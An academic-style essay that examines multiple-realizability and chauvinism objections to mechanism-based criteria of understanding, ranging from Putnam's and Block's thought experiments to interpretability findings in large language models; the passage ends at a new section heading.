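# Multiple realizability objections to mechanism-based criteria of understanding

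## What mechanism-based criteria of understanding say, and what multiple realizability is

Under a mechanism-based criterion of understanding, whether a person, an animal or a machine understands something depends on which internal structure or process produces its answers, as well as on whether the answers are right. The idea has become practical because researchers in mechanistic interpretability can now work out some of the computations inside trained neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. Critics raise two main objections. One is that the criteria are chauvinistic, because quite different mechanisms might give rise to the same understanding. The other is that people routinely credit each other with understanding without examining each other's brains.

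Suppose two pupils get full marks on the same test of fifty sums, in which every number is under thirteen. One has memorised the addition table up to twelve, and the other has learned to add. Most people would say that only the second pupil understands addition, even though their answers are identical. The difference may lie in what happened in each pupil's head during the test, where one retrieved the answers and the other calculated them. Or it may lie in what each pupil could do on a different test that included 47 + 85. The two usually go together, since calculating enables a pupil to solve 47 + 85, so everyday talk doesn't need to choose between them. The dispute over mechanism-based criteria is about whether understanding consists in the internal process or in the wider ability.

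Teachers know the problem well. Skemp (1976), in *Relational and Instrumental Understanding*, distinguished "knowing both what to do and why" from "rules without reasons", and admitted that until recently he would not have called the latter understanding at all. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes the well-known case of a twelve-year-old who was moving through his course faster than average. His teacher thought him one of her best pupils in mathematics and assumed he could not have got so far without understanding it. Interviews, with no need for a brain scan, revealed that he was passing the tests with rules he had made up and had little grasp of fractions or decimals.

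### Grasping connections and coping with new cases

Philosophers' accounts of understanding cover both ways in which the pupils differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) starts from the view that the objects of understanding are connections or relations. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that to understand a subject is to grasp the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. Other philosophers, including Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt, stress what this grasp enables a person to do. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Alison Hills speaks of "cognitive control". Someone can accept on a friend's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the one claim bears on the other and be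 unable to draw further inferences from the link.

Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan dispute that these abilities are unique to understanding. Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial", and Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, to know that the traffic light is red, one must be able to get the colour right if it changes.

The same entry reports John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle. When a visitor uses a map to grasp how the streets of Midtown Manhattan are laid out, the streets are the object and the map is the vehicle. A mechanism-based criterion concerns the vehicle, which is whatever carries the connections in a pupil's head or a network's parameters. This raises the question of how many different vehicles could carry the same connections.

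### Functionalism and multiple realizability

The standard view in the philosophy of mind is that many different mechanisms can produce the same mental state. This view comes from functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other internal states, not by its material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately crude account of pain. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and (if no stronger desire interferes) wincing or moaning. The firing of certain nerve fibres might play this role in humans, but if something else played it in a Martian made of silicon, the Martian would also be in pain.

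Functionalism differs from behaviourism, the view that only behaviour counts, and grew partly out of its failures. A good actor can show every sign of pain and feel none. Someone who believes that rain is coming may still leave the umbrella at home because they enjoy singing in the rain. What people do because of one mental state depends on their other mental states, so functionalists define each state partly by its relations to the others. A functionalist therefore already cares about what goes on inside a system, though not about what the system is made of.

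Multiple realizability is the thesis that different underlying structures can produce the same kind of mental state or ability. Hilary Putnam brought it into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to attack the identity theory, which holds that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that distinct physical kinds can realize some mental kinds. The second is that a mental kind realizable in this way is not identical to any one of those physical kinds. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. The argument is valid, and the first premise is the one that most needs support. Putnam supported it by citing mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses, which all seem able to feel pain despite having rather different nervous systems. He also cited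 merely possible creatures, such as androids and Martians full of green slime.

If octopuses feel pain and their nervous systems produce it differently, that is multiple *realization*, a fact about existing animals. The Martian example bears only on multiple *realizability*, which concerns what could be the case. One possible exception is enough to refute a definition, but actual cases count for more in an argument about what evidence to use.

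Not every physical difference makes for a different realization. Lawrence Shapiro gives the example of two corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium, that pull corks in just the same way, and he builds a dilemma on it. If two things do a job by means of the same causally relevant properties, they are not distinct realizations. If the relevant properties differ, the two have so little in common that hardly any generalisations cover both, and those that do are "numbingly dull", such as the truth that all mousetraps can catch mice. Carl Gillett objected that the dilemma assumes a particular account of realization, which Shapiro never defends. The dilemma still raises a problem for understanding. Two systems that both "understand addition" by entirely different means may turn out to share nothing except correct sums, and one may then wonder what calling it the same understanding adds.

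### Marr's levels and the question of grain

Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how one describes them. The usual framework for describing them comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* distinguishes three levels for explaining any device that processes information. He illustrates them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the task, meaning what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not change if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, those conditions define addition. The middle level is the algorithm and the way the device represents numbers. For example, it might use Arabic numerals, start with the rightmost digits and carry when a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical implementation,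 in wires and transistors or in nerve cells. The levels constrain each other only loosely. A child adding in columns may be following the same algorithm as the register, and two engineers once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

"The same ability, differently realized" can therefore mean two things. The child and the register run the same algorithm on different hardware, while someone who adds in columns and someone who counts up on their fingers do the same task with different algorithms. But the pupil who memorised the table and the pupil who can add also use different algorithms. A difference in algorithm is therefore not enough by itself for a criterion of understanding, because the difference between rote and method seems to matter a great deal, and the difference between two good methods seems not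 to matter at all.

This is a problem of grain, meaning how finely one describes a mechanism, from its exact wiring to an abstract algorithm. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that proponents of multiple realizability use whichever grain suits their argument. They describe mental states coarsely, so that a human and an octopus share one, and brain states finely, so that the two brains differ. Bechtel and Mundale argued that if both are described at the same grain, mental and neural kinds correspond across species. A critic of mechanism-based criteria could likewise describe understanding coarsely and mechanisms finely, and a defender could do the reverse.

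Millière and Rathkopf (2024) propose a grain for language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They want questions about what a model can do to stay empirical. If a competence is defined partly by its physical implementation, then a silicon system automatically lacks every human competence, and there is nothing left to investigate. So they set implementation aside and judge competence by how general a model's algorithm is. A model that had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent even if no human adds that way, but a model that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not, because it could not extend the table to new cases. This criterion sorts the pupils correctly, but it relies on how each pupil would do on new sums, which is a fact about ability.

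### Three tiers of understanding in a language model

Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026) gives the most developed mechanism-based account of understanding in language models. They argue that we can infer little about how a model predicts the next word from the fact that it was trained to do so. They therefore reject the view that such a model can only be matching surface statistics, making it a rough approximation of Ned Block's imagined lookup-table machine, which converses by retrieving stored replies. Like much of the literature above, they take understanding to be the grasp of connections. They look for structures inside models that make different kinds of connections, and arrange what they find in three tiers.

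Conceptual understanding is the lowest tier, and its corresponding structure is a *feature*. The activity of one layer of a network at a given moment is a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along it, the more active the feature is. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in various languages, so it connected different ways of presenting the same thing. It was most strongly active only when the bridge was in the input. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This intervention matters to Beckmann and Queloz because a feature that merely correlated with the bridge might not affect what the model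 writes.

The next kind, state-of-the-world understanding, requires *factual connections* between features. In an idealised case, a single large weight links the bridge feature to an "in San Francisco" feature, so that activating the first activates the second. In real models, a transformation spread over many weights has the same effect. These connections stay fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz also find a dynamic variety of this understanding in a small network trained on transcripts of Othello games. The network keeps an internal record of the board and updates it with each move.

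Principled understanding is at the top, and the structure there is a *circuit*, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. Instead of relying on separate memorised facts, the model has learned a procedure that produces them all. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by combining rotations around a circle. They don't count every circuit as principled understanding. An *induction head* is a pair of components that, given "Michael", looks back through the text for an earlier "Michael", finds "Jordan" after it and predicts "Jordan" again. It works on any repeated sequence, but they place it below principled understanding because it copies a pattern without connecting any facts.

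### Three readings of the criterion

There are at least three accounts of how these structures relate to understanding, and much of the argument about mechanism-based criteria goes wrong by switching between them.

On the *specific* reading, a system understands only if it has one particular structure, such as features in the form of directions or the algorithm that humans use. On the *generic* reading, a system understands only if it has some structure of a general type, such as one that brings many cases under a single procedure, whatever the procedure is and whatever runs it. Both readings treat the structure as constitutive, meaning that having it is part of what understanding is. On the *evidential* reading, the structure is a sign of something else, most plausibly an ability that is general and robust (it survives changes in irrelevant features of the task), and is not itself required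 for understanding. For example, finding a circuit for addition is a reason to expect correct sums in future.

The specific reading does not fit what Beckmann and Queloz write. They call features "functionally analogous" to human concepts, which concerns a structure's function rather than its form. They count the clock-face circuit as a grasp of principle, even though hardly anyone does arithmetic with trigonometry. They end by calling for conceptions of understanding "decoupled from the specificities of human understanding".

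Their wording gives some support to each of the other two readings. The word "indicators" in the title suits the evidential reading, since an indicator is normally a sign of something other than itself. Yet they also describe each variety of understanding as "grounded in a computational mechanism", and say of models that rely purely on memorised answers or shallow shortcuts that "they clearly fail to understand". That last remark denies that these models understand because of their mechanism, regardless of their answers. This is a constitutive requirement, but a loose one, since it can be met without features or circuits as long as the model uses something better than memory and shortcuts. The paper is best read as leaving both options open.

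Most of its argument aims to show that having certain structures is enough to warrant talk of understanding. A sufficient condition doesn't rule out understanding in systems that fail to meet it, so a critic who objects to what mechanism-based criteria exclude has to show that they treat some structure as necessary.

### The two objections

The first objection takes its name from Block, who used "chauvinism" for the fault of denying mental properties to systems that have them, and "liberalism" for the opposite fault of ascribing them to systems that lack them. The chauvinism objection adapts Putnam's argument:

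1. Different underlying structures can produce one and the same mental ability.
2. Understanding is an ability of this kind.
3. If different structures can produce an ability, a system can have the ability without having any particular one of those structures.
4. A mechanism-based criterion makes one particular structure a condition of understanding.
5. So a mechanism-based criterion denies understanding to some possible systems that have it.

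This argument applies directly to the specific reading and probably defeats it. Against the generic reading, step 4 is false, because the criterion requires only a structure of a certain type. To repair the argument, the critic would have to show that the structures capable of producing understanding have nothing relevant in common even at the level of detail the criterion uses. Putnam himself later defended a claim of roughly this strength. In 1988 he argued that systems in *different* computational states can share a mental kind, and turned multiple realizability against the functionalism it had once supported. A defender of the generic reading can respond by describing the required type of structure more abstractly. But if the description becomes too abstract, the requirement becomes "whatever structure it takes to get new cases right", which is a claim about ability stated in mechanical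 terms.

The objection as stated does not apply to the evidential reading, which does not make any particular structure a condition of understanding. The evidential reading can still be applied in a chauvinist way. Millière and Rathkopf define "mechanistic chauvinism" as the tendency to treat any substantive difference from human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality. Someone can make this mistake about evidence without having any view on what understanding consists in.

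The attribution objection starts from everyday practice:

1. People often have good reason to credit one another with understanding.
2. They go by what others say and do, and do not inspect anyone's brain.
3. So one can have good reason to credit a person with understanding without inspecting the mechanism.
4. The same standard of evidence should apply to machines as to people.
5. So one can have good reason to credit a machine with understanding without inspecting the mechanism.

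The conclusion is about evidence, so it does not formally refute the constitutive readings. People reliably identified water for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemistry, yet its chemistry is what makes it water. Similarly, a certain kind of mechanism might be part of what understanding is even though nobody checks for it. To rule this out, a critic has to add that everyday practice settles what the word "understanding" means and that this meaning doesn't include a hidden mechanism. Even without that addition, the objection counts against the demand that nobody credit a machine with understanding until someone has looked inside. Defenders of the evidential reading need not make that demand, because inspection can be useful evidence even if it isn't indispensable.

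Step 4 is the most doubtful. Millière and Rathkopf note that when psychologists infer a capacity from a person's performance, they rely on many background assumptions about how humans typically work, and that there is no a priori reason to expect those assumptions to hold for language models. Beckmann and Queloz go further, arguing that because language models run a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms side by side, behaviour that would justify crediting a human with understanding may not justify crediting a model with it.

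## Thought experiments: Martians, lookup tables and the charge of chauvinism

The chauvinism objection began as an argument about pain. In *The Nature of Mental States*, first published in 1967, Putnam asked what someone would have to find to show that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. The state would have to be possible in the brains of all the animals he cited, from mammals to octopuses, and of any extraterrestrial capable of pain, but not in the brain of any creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam accepted that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells but have virtually the same structure, so evolution might also produce the same physical basis for pain everywhere. But the identity theorist needs this to be true of every mental state. The theory would be false if mammals and octopuses shared even one state, such as hunger,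 that had a different physical basis in each, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is such a state. His claim was about biology, so evidence from brains could still refute it.

Putnam thought that whether a creature is in pain depends on its internal organization. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by a table that gives, for each internal state and set of sensory inputs, the probabilities of what the creature will do and which state it will enter next. Two creatures described by the same table share a functional organization, whatever they are made of. He added that a creature capable of pain probably needs something like preferences and some way of learning from experience. He also rejected the view that pain is a disposition to behave in certain ways. People judge from behaviour that an animal is in pain, but they also judge that a stove is hot without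 measuring the energy of its molecules, and heat is still that energy. For Putnam, similar behaviour is a reason to suspect a similar functional organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

Michael Dummett applied a similar thought to understanding a language. In 1976 he imagined a Martian who learned to speak a human language, or a robot that behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker. He held that we could credit either with implicit knowledge of how the language works, with as much right as we credit a human speaker, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different". Block quotes this passage in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) and accepts about half of it. He agrees that a different mechanism is no bar to having a mind, but denies that the mechanism matters only through its effects on what a speaker does or would do. Much of the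 dispute about chauvinism depends on keeping these two claims separate, because the Martian example is good evidence for the first but little evidence for the second.

### Block's dilemma

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block turned Putnam's argument against functionalism itself. Functionalists accused identity theorists of chauvinism and behaviourists of liberalism, since a behaviourist credits a system with a desire whenever its outputs depend on its inputs in the right way, whatever happens in between. Block argued that functionalists commit one fault or the other themselves, depending on where they get their account of what mental states do.

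A functionalist can define pain by a collection of common-sense platitudes, such as that it makes people worry and wince. Block thought this approach counted far too many things as having minds. He imagined giving each of the billion people in China a two-way radio and one small rule to follow, of the form "if the current state is this and that signal arrives, send this output and change the state". Together the rules make up a table that describes a particular person, and for an hour the population uses them to run an artificial body. By the common-sense definition, this crowd has the person's mental states, but Block doubted that it had any, especially feelings.

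Putnam had tried to exclude such cases (his example was a swarm of bees) by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can have parts that separately have the right organization. Block found the stipulation ad hoc. He described colonists on a distant planet whose bodies gradually come to be made of tiny spaceships, whose crews fly them so as to imitate electrons and protons. The colonists would presumably go on thinking and feeling as before.

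The alternative is to define mental states by the causal roles that psychologists discover in human beings. This definition is strict enough to exclude a crowd that merely satisfies the platitudes, but it also excludes Block's Martians. In his story, we trade with them, read their journals, watch their films, and find them about as different from us as other people are. Psychologists from the two planets then discover that humans and Martians differ inside as much as two deliberately designed products could. Some capacities are innate in one species and learned in the other. One kind of brain may use more memory to save computation, while the other does the reverse. Block wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians do not really think or enjoy the films. Speaks (2018) points out in *Liberalism, chauvinism, and the problem of missing qualia* that this is the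 argument from multiple realizability again, with a version of functionalism as its target.

Some functionalists may accept this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of those who define mental states by scientific psychology think it appropriate to attribute our mental states only to creatures that are psychologically like us. That restriction is hard to accept for understanding. If a Martian refereed papers for a human physics journal and caught the errors, it is unclear what anyone would gain by refusing to say that it understood physics.

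Block saw one possible way out, a theory of mental states that covers Martians as well as humans, which he called universal psychology. Psychologists would have to decide which creatures to study before they had a theory of what a mind is. Other sciences start from intuitive cases and revise as they go, but Block thought it was too early to tell whether psychologists could do the same. A defender of the generic reading of a mechanism-based criterion needs a similar theory, since that reading presupposes some description of what goes on inside everything that understands.

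Block found the same difficulty in describing a system's inputs and outputs. If functionalists describe them as nerve impulses, they exclude machines from having minds. If they describe them only as "input 1" and "output 2", the economy of Bolivia could count as a mind if someone rich enough manipulated its credits and debits to follow the right pattern. Block took it as given that the economy of Bolivia has no mental states.

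The liberal side of this dilemma is weaker for understanding than for pain. *Troubles with Functionalism* allows that a system that reproduced all of human psychology, not just its common-sense outline, would share our beliefs and any other states psychologists can explain. Block's remaining doubt was about feelings. If understanding is more like belief than like an itch, a crowd that carried out all of human psychology might well understand things.

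Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, held that intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something, is a product of causal features of the brain, and that running a program is never sufficient for it. He argued that a person could carry out the steps of the program and still lack the relevant mental states. In his well-known example, someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle allowed that a machine other than a brain could think, provided that its internal causal powers were equivalent to those of a brain. A Martian made of different stuff might therefore be able to think, but neither its conversation nor its program would be enough to show that it could.

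Block disagreed with Searle at the time. He thought that some systems in which a person shuffles symbols are intelligent, and that others are not, because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among our mental states. A fine-grained version of that standard would exclude his own Martians. He has since moved towards a biological view, at least of consciousness. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, cites him as a defender of "organicism", the view that only a biological organism can have a mind comparable to a human one, and adds that few people hold it.

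### How the lookup-table machine works

The best argument for placing requirements on a system's internal workings comes from Blockhead, the philosophers' nickname for a machine that Block designed to refute a definition of intelligence. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not being clever.

The definition derives from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are unreliable because they might reject an intelligent machine whose style seems mechanical, and because they are easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning statements into questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. So Block dropped the judge and made the behaviourist a large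 concession by supposing that someone could define a "sensible" reply without circularity. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person still has this capacity, and so does someone who chooses to play dumb.

This definition survives the usual objections to behaviourism. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is much harder to see how something without intelligence could pretend to be intelligent in every possible conversation. Block answered that it could do so by looking up its replies in a table of stored conversations.

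A typist can type only finitely many different sequences of sentences in an hour. Block imagined a very large team, with a very large grant, that lists all the sequences in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To keep the replies convincing, the team imagines a definite character giving them, and he proposed his Aunt Bertha. The machine then does the following:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
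2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.

It continues like this until the hour is up.

The machine has to store whole conversations because the right reply depends on what was said earlier. If the judge opens with "Why?", a sensible reply is "Why what?". If Aunt Bertha has just said that she can't stand opera, a sensible reply to "Why?" is some remark about the singing. The team therefore needs a reply for every possible history, and the number of histories multiplies with each turn.

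Block also described a machine that needs less storage. It keeps the conversations in a branching tree, with one reply to each remark at each point. In a toy version where the judge can choose from only ten remarks at each turn, the tree needs 10 replies for the first exchange. Each reply can be followed by ten further remarks, so the second exchange adds 100 replies and the third adds 1,000. If the team instead lists every complete conversation and allows three sensible replies to each remark, the list becomes 30 times longer with each exchange.

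| Exchanges | Replies stored in the tree | Complete conversations in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 110 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 27,000 |
| 10 | about 11 billion | about 590 trillion |

With *b* possible remarks and *n* exchanges, the tree holds *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ⁿ replies. For English, Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes "utterly arbitrarily" that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. If the judge types half of the sentences, the same arithmetic still gives a tree of about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

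The pupil who memorised the addition table has a mild form of this problem. A table for all pairs of numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, and one for all pairs below 1,000 has a million. The pupil who adds in columns can add the larger numbers without learning any new facts.

### What the machine shows

Block's machine can, by construction, reply sensibly to anything a judge types for an hour, yet he says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent also depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism.

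Block answers the charge of chauvinism by ruling out only one way of producing behaviour, searching a list, and leaving all the others open. He does not argue that intelligence requires any particular kind of processing. His argument does not exclude the Martians, because their brains, however oddly they work, do not merely search a list. A person can consistently hold that no mere list-searcher is intelligent while doubting that all intelligent things have some process in common.

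Block considered the complaint that even this is chauvinistic. On this view, the machine may lack our intelligence, but we lack its "shmintelligence", and we have no grounds for calling ours better. Block replied that he objected to the machine because its processing lacks a certain "richness", not because it is different from us. This richness might have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He wished that he could say more about it, but did not think his argument required it, since we could reject a definition of life that included paper clips without having a better one.

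That is a fair reply from someone who only wants to refute a definition, but anyone who wants a criterion has to specify how much richness is enough. The Martians show why this is difficult. One design option in *Troubles with Functionalism* was to use as much memory as necessary to save on computation, and a designer who took that option far enough would end up with a lookup table. Block thinks it is chauvinistic to discount the Martian whose brain relies heavily on memory, but correct to discount the machine that relies on nothing else. He doesn't say where to draw the line between them. There may be no sharp line, and the cases at either end can be clear without one, but anyone applying a criterion to real systems will encounter many cases in the middle.

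The view that understanding is a grasp of connections suggests one thing the machine lacks. Suppose the team decides that Aunt Bertha grew up in Leeds, not Hull. They would have to find and rewrite every stored reply that touches on her childhood, and if they missed one, nothing in the machine would correct it. When a person discovers that she was wrong about such a fact, she changes one belief, and her answers to hundreds of questions change with it. This difference is internal and need not show up in an hour's conversation. It is also coarse enough that a great many Martian designs could fall on the same side of it as human brains. On this account, the argument may be stronger for understanding than it was for intelligence. The machine's replies about Leeds agree with one another only because the team saw the connections between them when writing them.

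### Replies to the machine

Nobody could build the machine, but Block answered that he needed only its logical possibility, since the definition he was attacking is a claim about what intelligence is. He also tried to make the machine less far-fetched. He suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, which would allow unlimited storage in a small space. The judge might have to use Basic English, which has 850 words. And most people would get bored in a long test and start to ramble, so a machine that just had to match most people might need only a modest number of stored conversations and some of Weizenbaum's tricks. Block admitted that such measures only delay the combinatorial explosion.

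His answer is adequate for a claim about what intelligence is, but the machine's practical impossibility matters a lot for what counts as evidence of intelligence. If nothing can store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, then anything that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject the judge chooses is not relying on pure retrieval, and we can know this from the conversation alone. The machine therefore supports a claim about what understanding consists in, but gives little support to the demand that nobody credit a system with understanding before looking inside it. The hybrid with the bag of tricks is more worrying in practice because someone could build it, and whether a judge caught it would depend on how searching the questions were.

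Others have tried to build the practical limits into the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. Drawing on this idea, Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by some method that averts the explosion. This definition excludes the list-searcher, but Block replied that it does so by restricting internal processing, as he had argued a definition must. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a system need only postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, but if it must avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not. Pelczar objects that inefficiency does not show a lack of intelligence, just as warm-blooded animals still regulate their temperature even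 though they use more energy to do so than cold-blooded ones.

The machine also has a fixed limit and cannot respond after sixty minutes, whereas people seem able to carry on. Block replied that people have limits too, since they die, and nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A critic can reply that people *would* carry on if they had unlimited time and memory. But the critic then has to talk about mechanisms, to specify which parts of a person get the extra memory and which stay as they are.

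This exchange also bears on abilities outside the Turing test, such as arithmetic. We say that a pupil who adds in columns can add numbers of any length, although she would die before finishing some of the sums. We mean roughly that her method has no built-in limit on length. If so, the general ability that some people want to use as a criterion of understanding, instead of a mechanism, may itself be partly a fact about the mechanism. A critic can avoid this by counting only abilities that people could actually show, such as adding ten-digit numbers. Those are general enough for most purposes, but a large enough lookup table could also produce the same answers.

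Another objection is that Block's remark about the lookup machine, "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers", would apply to any machine. Block replies that if engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems, its solutions are its own achievement, much as children's intelligence is their own and not their parents'. But when the lookup machine makes a pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones's play is no evidence of his intelligence, because he copies each grandmaster's moves against the other.

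In a note, Block imagines the same machine coming into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, and says that it would be just as unintelligent because its processing is just as elementary. The programmers' intelligence therefore explains why the machine's performance misleads us, but not why the machine is unintelligent. Similarly, if a system has learned from human writing, the human origin of what it stores does not by itself show that it fails to understand that material. On Block's considered view, understanding depends on what the system does with the material.

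In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour and not, as Block does, to its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports some version of behaviourism, and directly denies mechanism-based criteria by endorsing Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

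To defend this claim, a behaviourist has to find something wrong with what the machine says, even though Block stipulated that every reply is sensible. The machine cannot discuss this morning's news or describe a picture that the judge holds up, and its words have no connection with anything beyond the keyboard. These real defects of behaviour would be enough to explain why many people think that the typed version doesn't understand what it types.

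Block anticipated some of this. He pointed out that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years is still intelligent. More importantly, he argued that the senses can pass on only finitely many distinguishable signals in a finite time, so a robot could in principle carry a table for everything it might see, hear or touch. Such a robot would describe the picture, and within its programmed lifetime it would act in every situation just as a person would. A behaviourist who still denies that the robot is intelligent will have trouble pointing to a behavioural difference between it and a person. The behavioural explanation is plausible for the machine Block first described, but much less so for the robot.

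### How much internal organization functionalists require

The remaining option is to say that the machine has a mind. Pelczar takes this option and presents himself as dissenting from the currently dominant view, which he calls mainstream functionalism. On that view, a brain's internal wiring matters as well as how its outputs depend on its inputs. Mainstream functionalists disagree about how closely a system must resemble a human brain to have a mind, but according to Pelczar they all deny that the lookup machine has one.

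Pelczar's own version of the machine is a computer that takes over from a person's brain and runs a vast workbook of spreadsheets. Each sheet pairs every possible state of the person's senses with a bodily response and the number of the sheet to open next. The sheet number is needed because, with only one sheet, the body would always respond to the same stimulus in the same way and could not learn. Pelczar argues that this system has all the person's beliefs and desires (he treats conscious experience separately). He says our beliefs and desires are whatever features of us are primarily responsible for our behaviour and dispositions. He identifies these as features of how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, which the workbook reproduces exactly. He adds that natural selection favoured brains for what they led bodies to do, and favoured their wiring only as a means to that.

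Pelczar concedes that mainstream functionalists can resist both arguments if they have a good reason for requiring more. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson offer one. They argue that a person's thoughts on Monday help to shape the state that governs her responses on Tuesday, whereas the lookup machine is "mostly written down in advance" and only the active entry changes. Pelczar replies that the sheet now open does depend on which sheets were open before. He also doesn't see why it should matter that someone wrote the contents down beforehand. He argues that a person would still have her beliefs even if a demon had listed all the possible states of her brain before she was born and, at every moment, pushed her brain into the next state on the list.

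Perhaps she would still understand. But her brain still passes through all its usual internal states, with their usual structure, and the demon only moves it from one to the next. The workbook has no such states. A mainstream functionalist can therefore accept that she understands and still deny that the workbook does.

If Pelczar is right, any internal requirement on understanding is chauvinistic, even one that rules out only pure retrieval. But if the mainstream view is right, most functionalists already accept some mechanism-based criterion. Since their own accounts describe a system's internal workings, they can object to other such criteria only for describing those workings too finely.

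The charge of chauvinism succeeds easily against a criterion that requires human wiring, because Martians without neurons could do everything that leads us to credit each other with understanding. It also succeeds against a criterion that requires human algorithms, because the Martians in Block's story process information quite differently from us, and this does not weaken the case for their having minds. But these Martians do not show that it is chauvinistic to rule out pure retrieval, since none of them is a pure retriever. To show that, a critic would need an example of something that only retrieves stored replies and yet clearly understands. The obvious candidate is the lookup machine, but most of the philosophers who have considered it think that it understands nothing.

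The lookup-table argument relies on an intuition about a device larger than the universe, so it calls for some caution. Block himself warned that intuitions about strange minds are easy to manipulate and that we should ask where they come from. He thought that this one came from the extreme simplicity of what the machine does.

Block was less confident that the ban on retrieval could grow into a full criterion. He describes a computer that predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body, and uses the results to control a robot. It retrieves nothing, need not suffer any exponential explosion, and can run indefinitely. Block was inclined to think that it isn't intelligent either, although he admitted that he had only sketched an argument. He concluded that unintelligent systems which pass the test may have no interesting type of processing in common.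 In that case, a ban on retrieval would be one entry on an open-ended list of things that understanding is not, and the generic reading would still lack a description of what understanding systems share. Many functionalists would say that a faithful enough simulation of a thinker thinks, and Block's case against the particle computer is weaker than his case against the table.

### Mechanistic chauvinism

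In their work on language models, Millière and Rathkopf agree with Block about both the Martians and the lookup table. They reject mechanistic chauvinism, which they sum up in the slogan that all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds, but they also deny competence to a model that relies on memorised sums.

Millière and Rathkopf consider an objection that Block did not have to face. It holds that human cognition is the only proper yardstick for language models, because humans are the only undisputed example of cognition that runs on language and the models learn from text that humans wrote. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human cognition is a good starting point. They treat human competences as "investigative kinds", a term from Ali Boyle, which researchers use to decide what to look for first, not as necessary conditions. As researchers discover how models work, they can revise the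 categories, and may end up with a set that fits machines better than people. This is close to how Block hoped a universal psychology might start, except that researchers now have actual nonhuman systems to study.

Millière and Rathkopf reject lookup tables for a different reason than Block does. They fault the table of sums for failing on new cases. Block's machine encounters no new cases during its hour, because the team has provided for them all, and he still denies that it is intelligent. His objection, unlike theirs, doesn't depend on the system's ability running out somewhere. On Millière and Rathkopf's reasoning, the table is evidence against understanding only because it limits what the system can do, so one can reject it without making any mechanism part of what understanding is. Experimenters can check whether looking inside a network reveals such limits before ordinary tests do.

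## Evidence from brains on whether one ability can have different mechanisms

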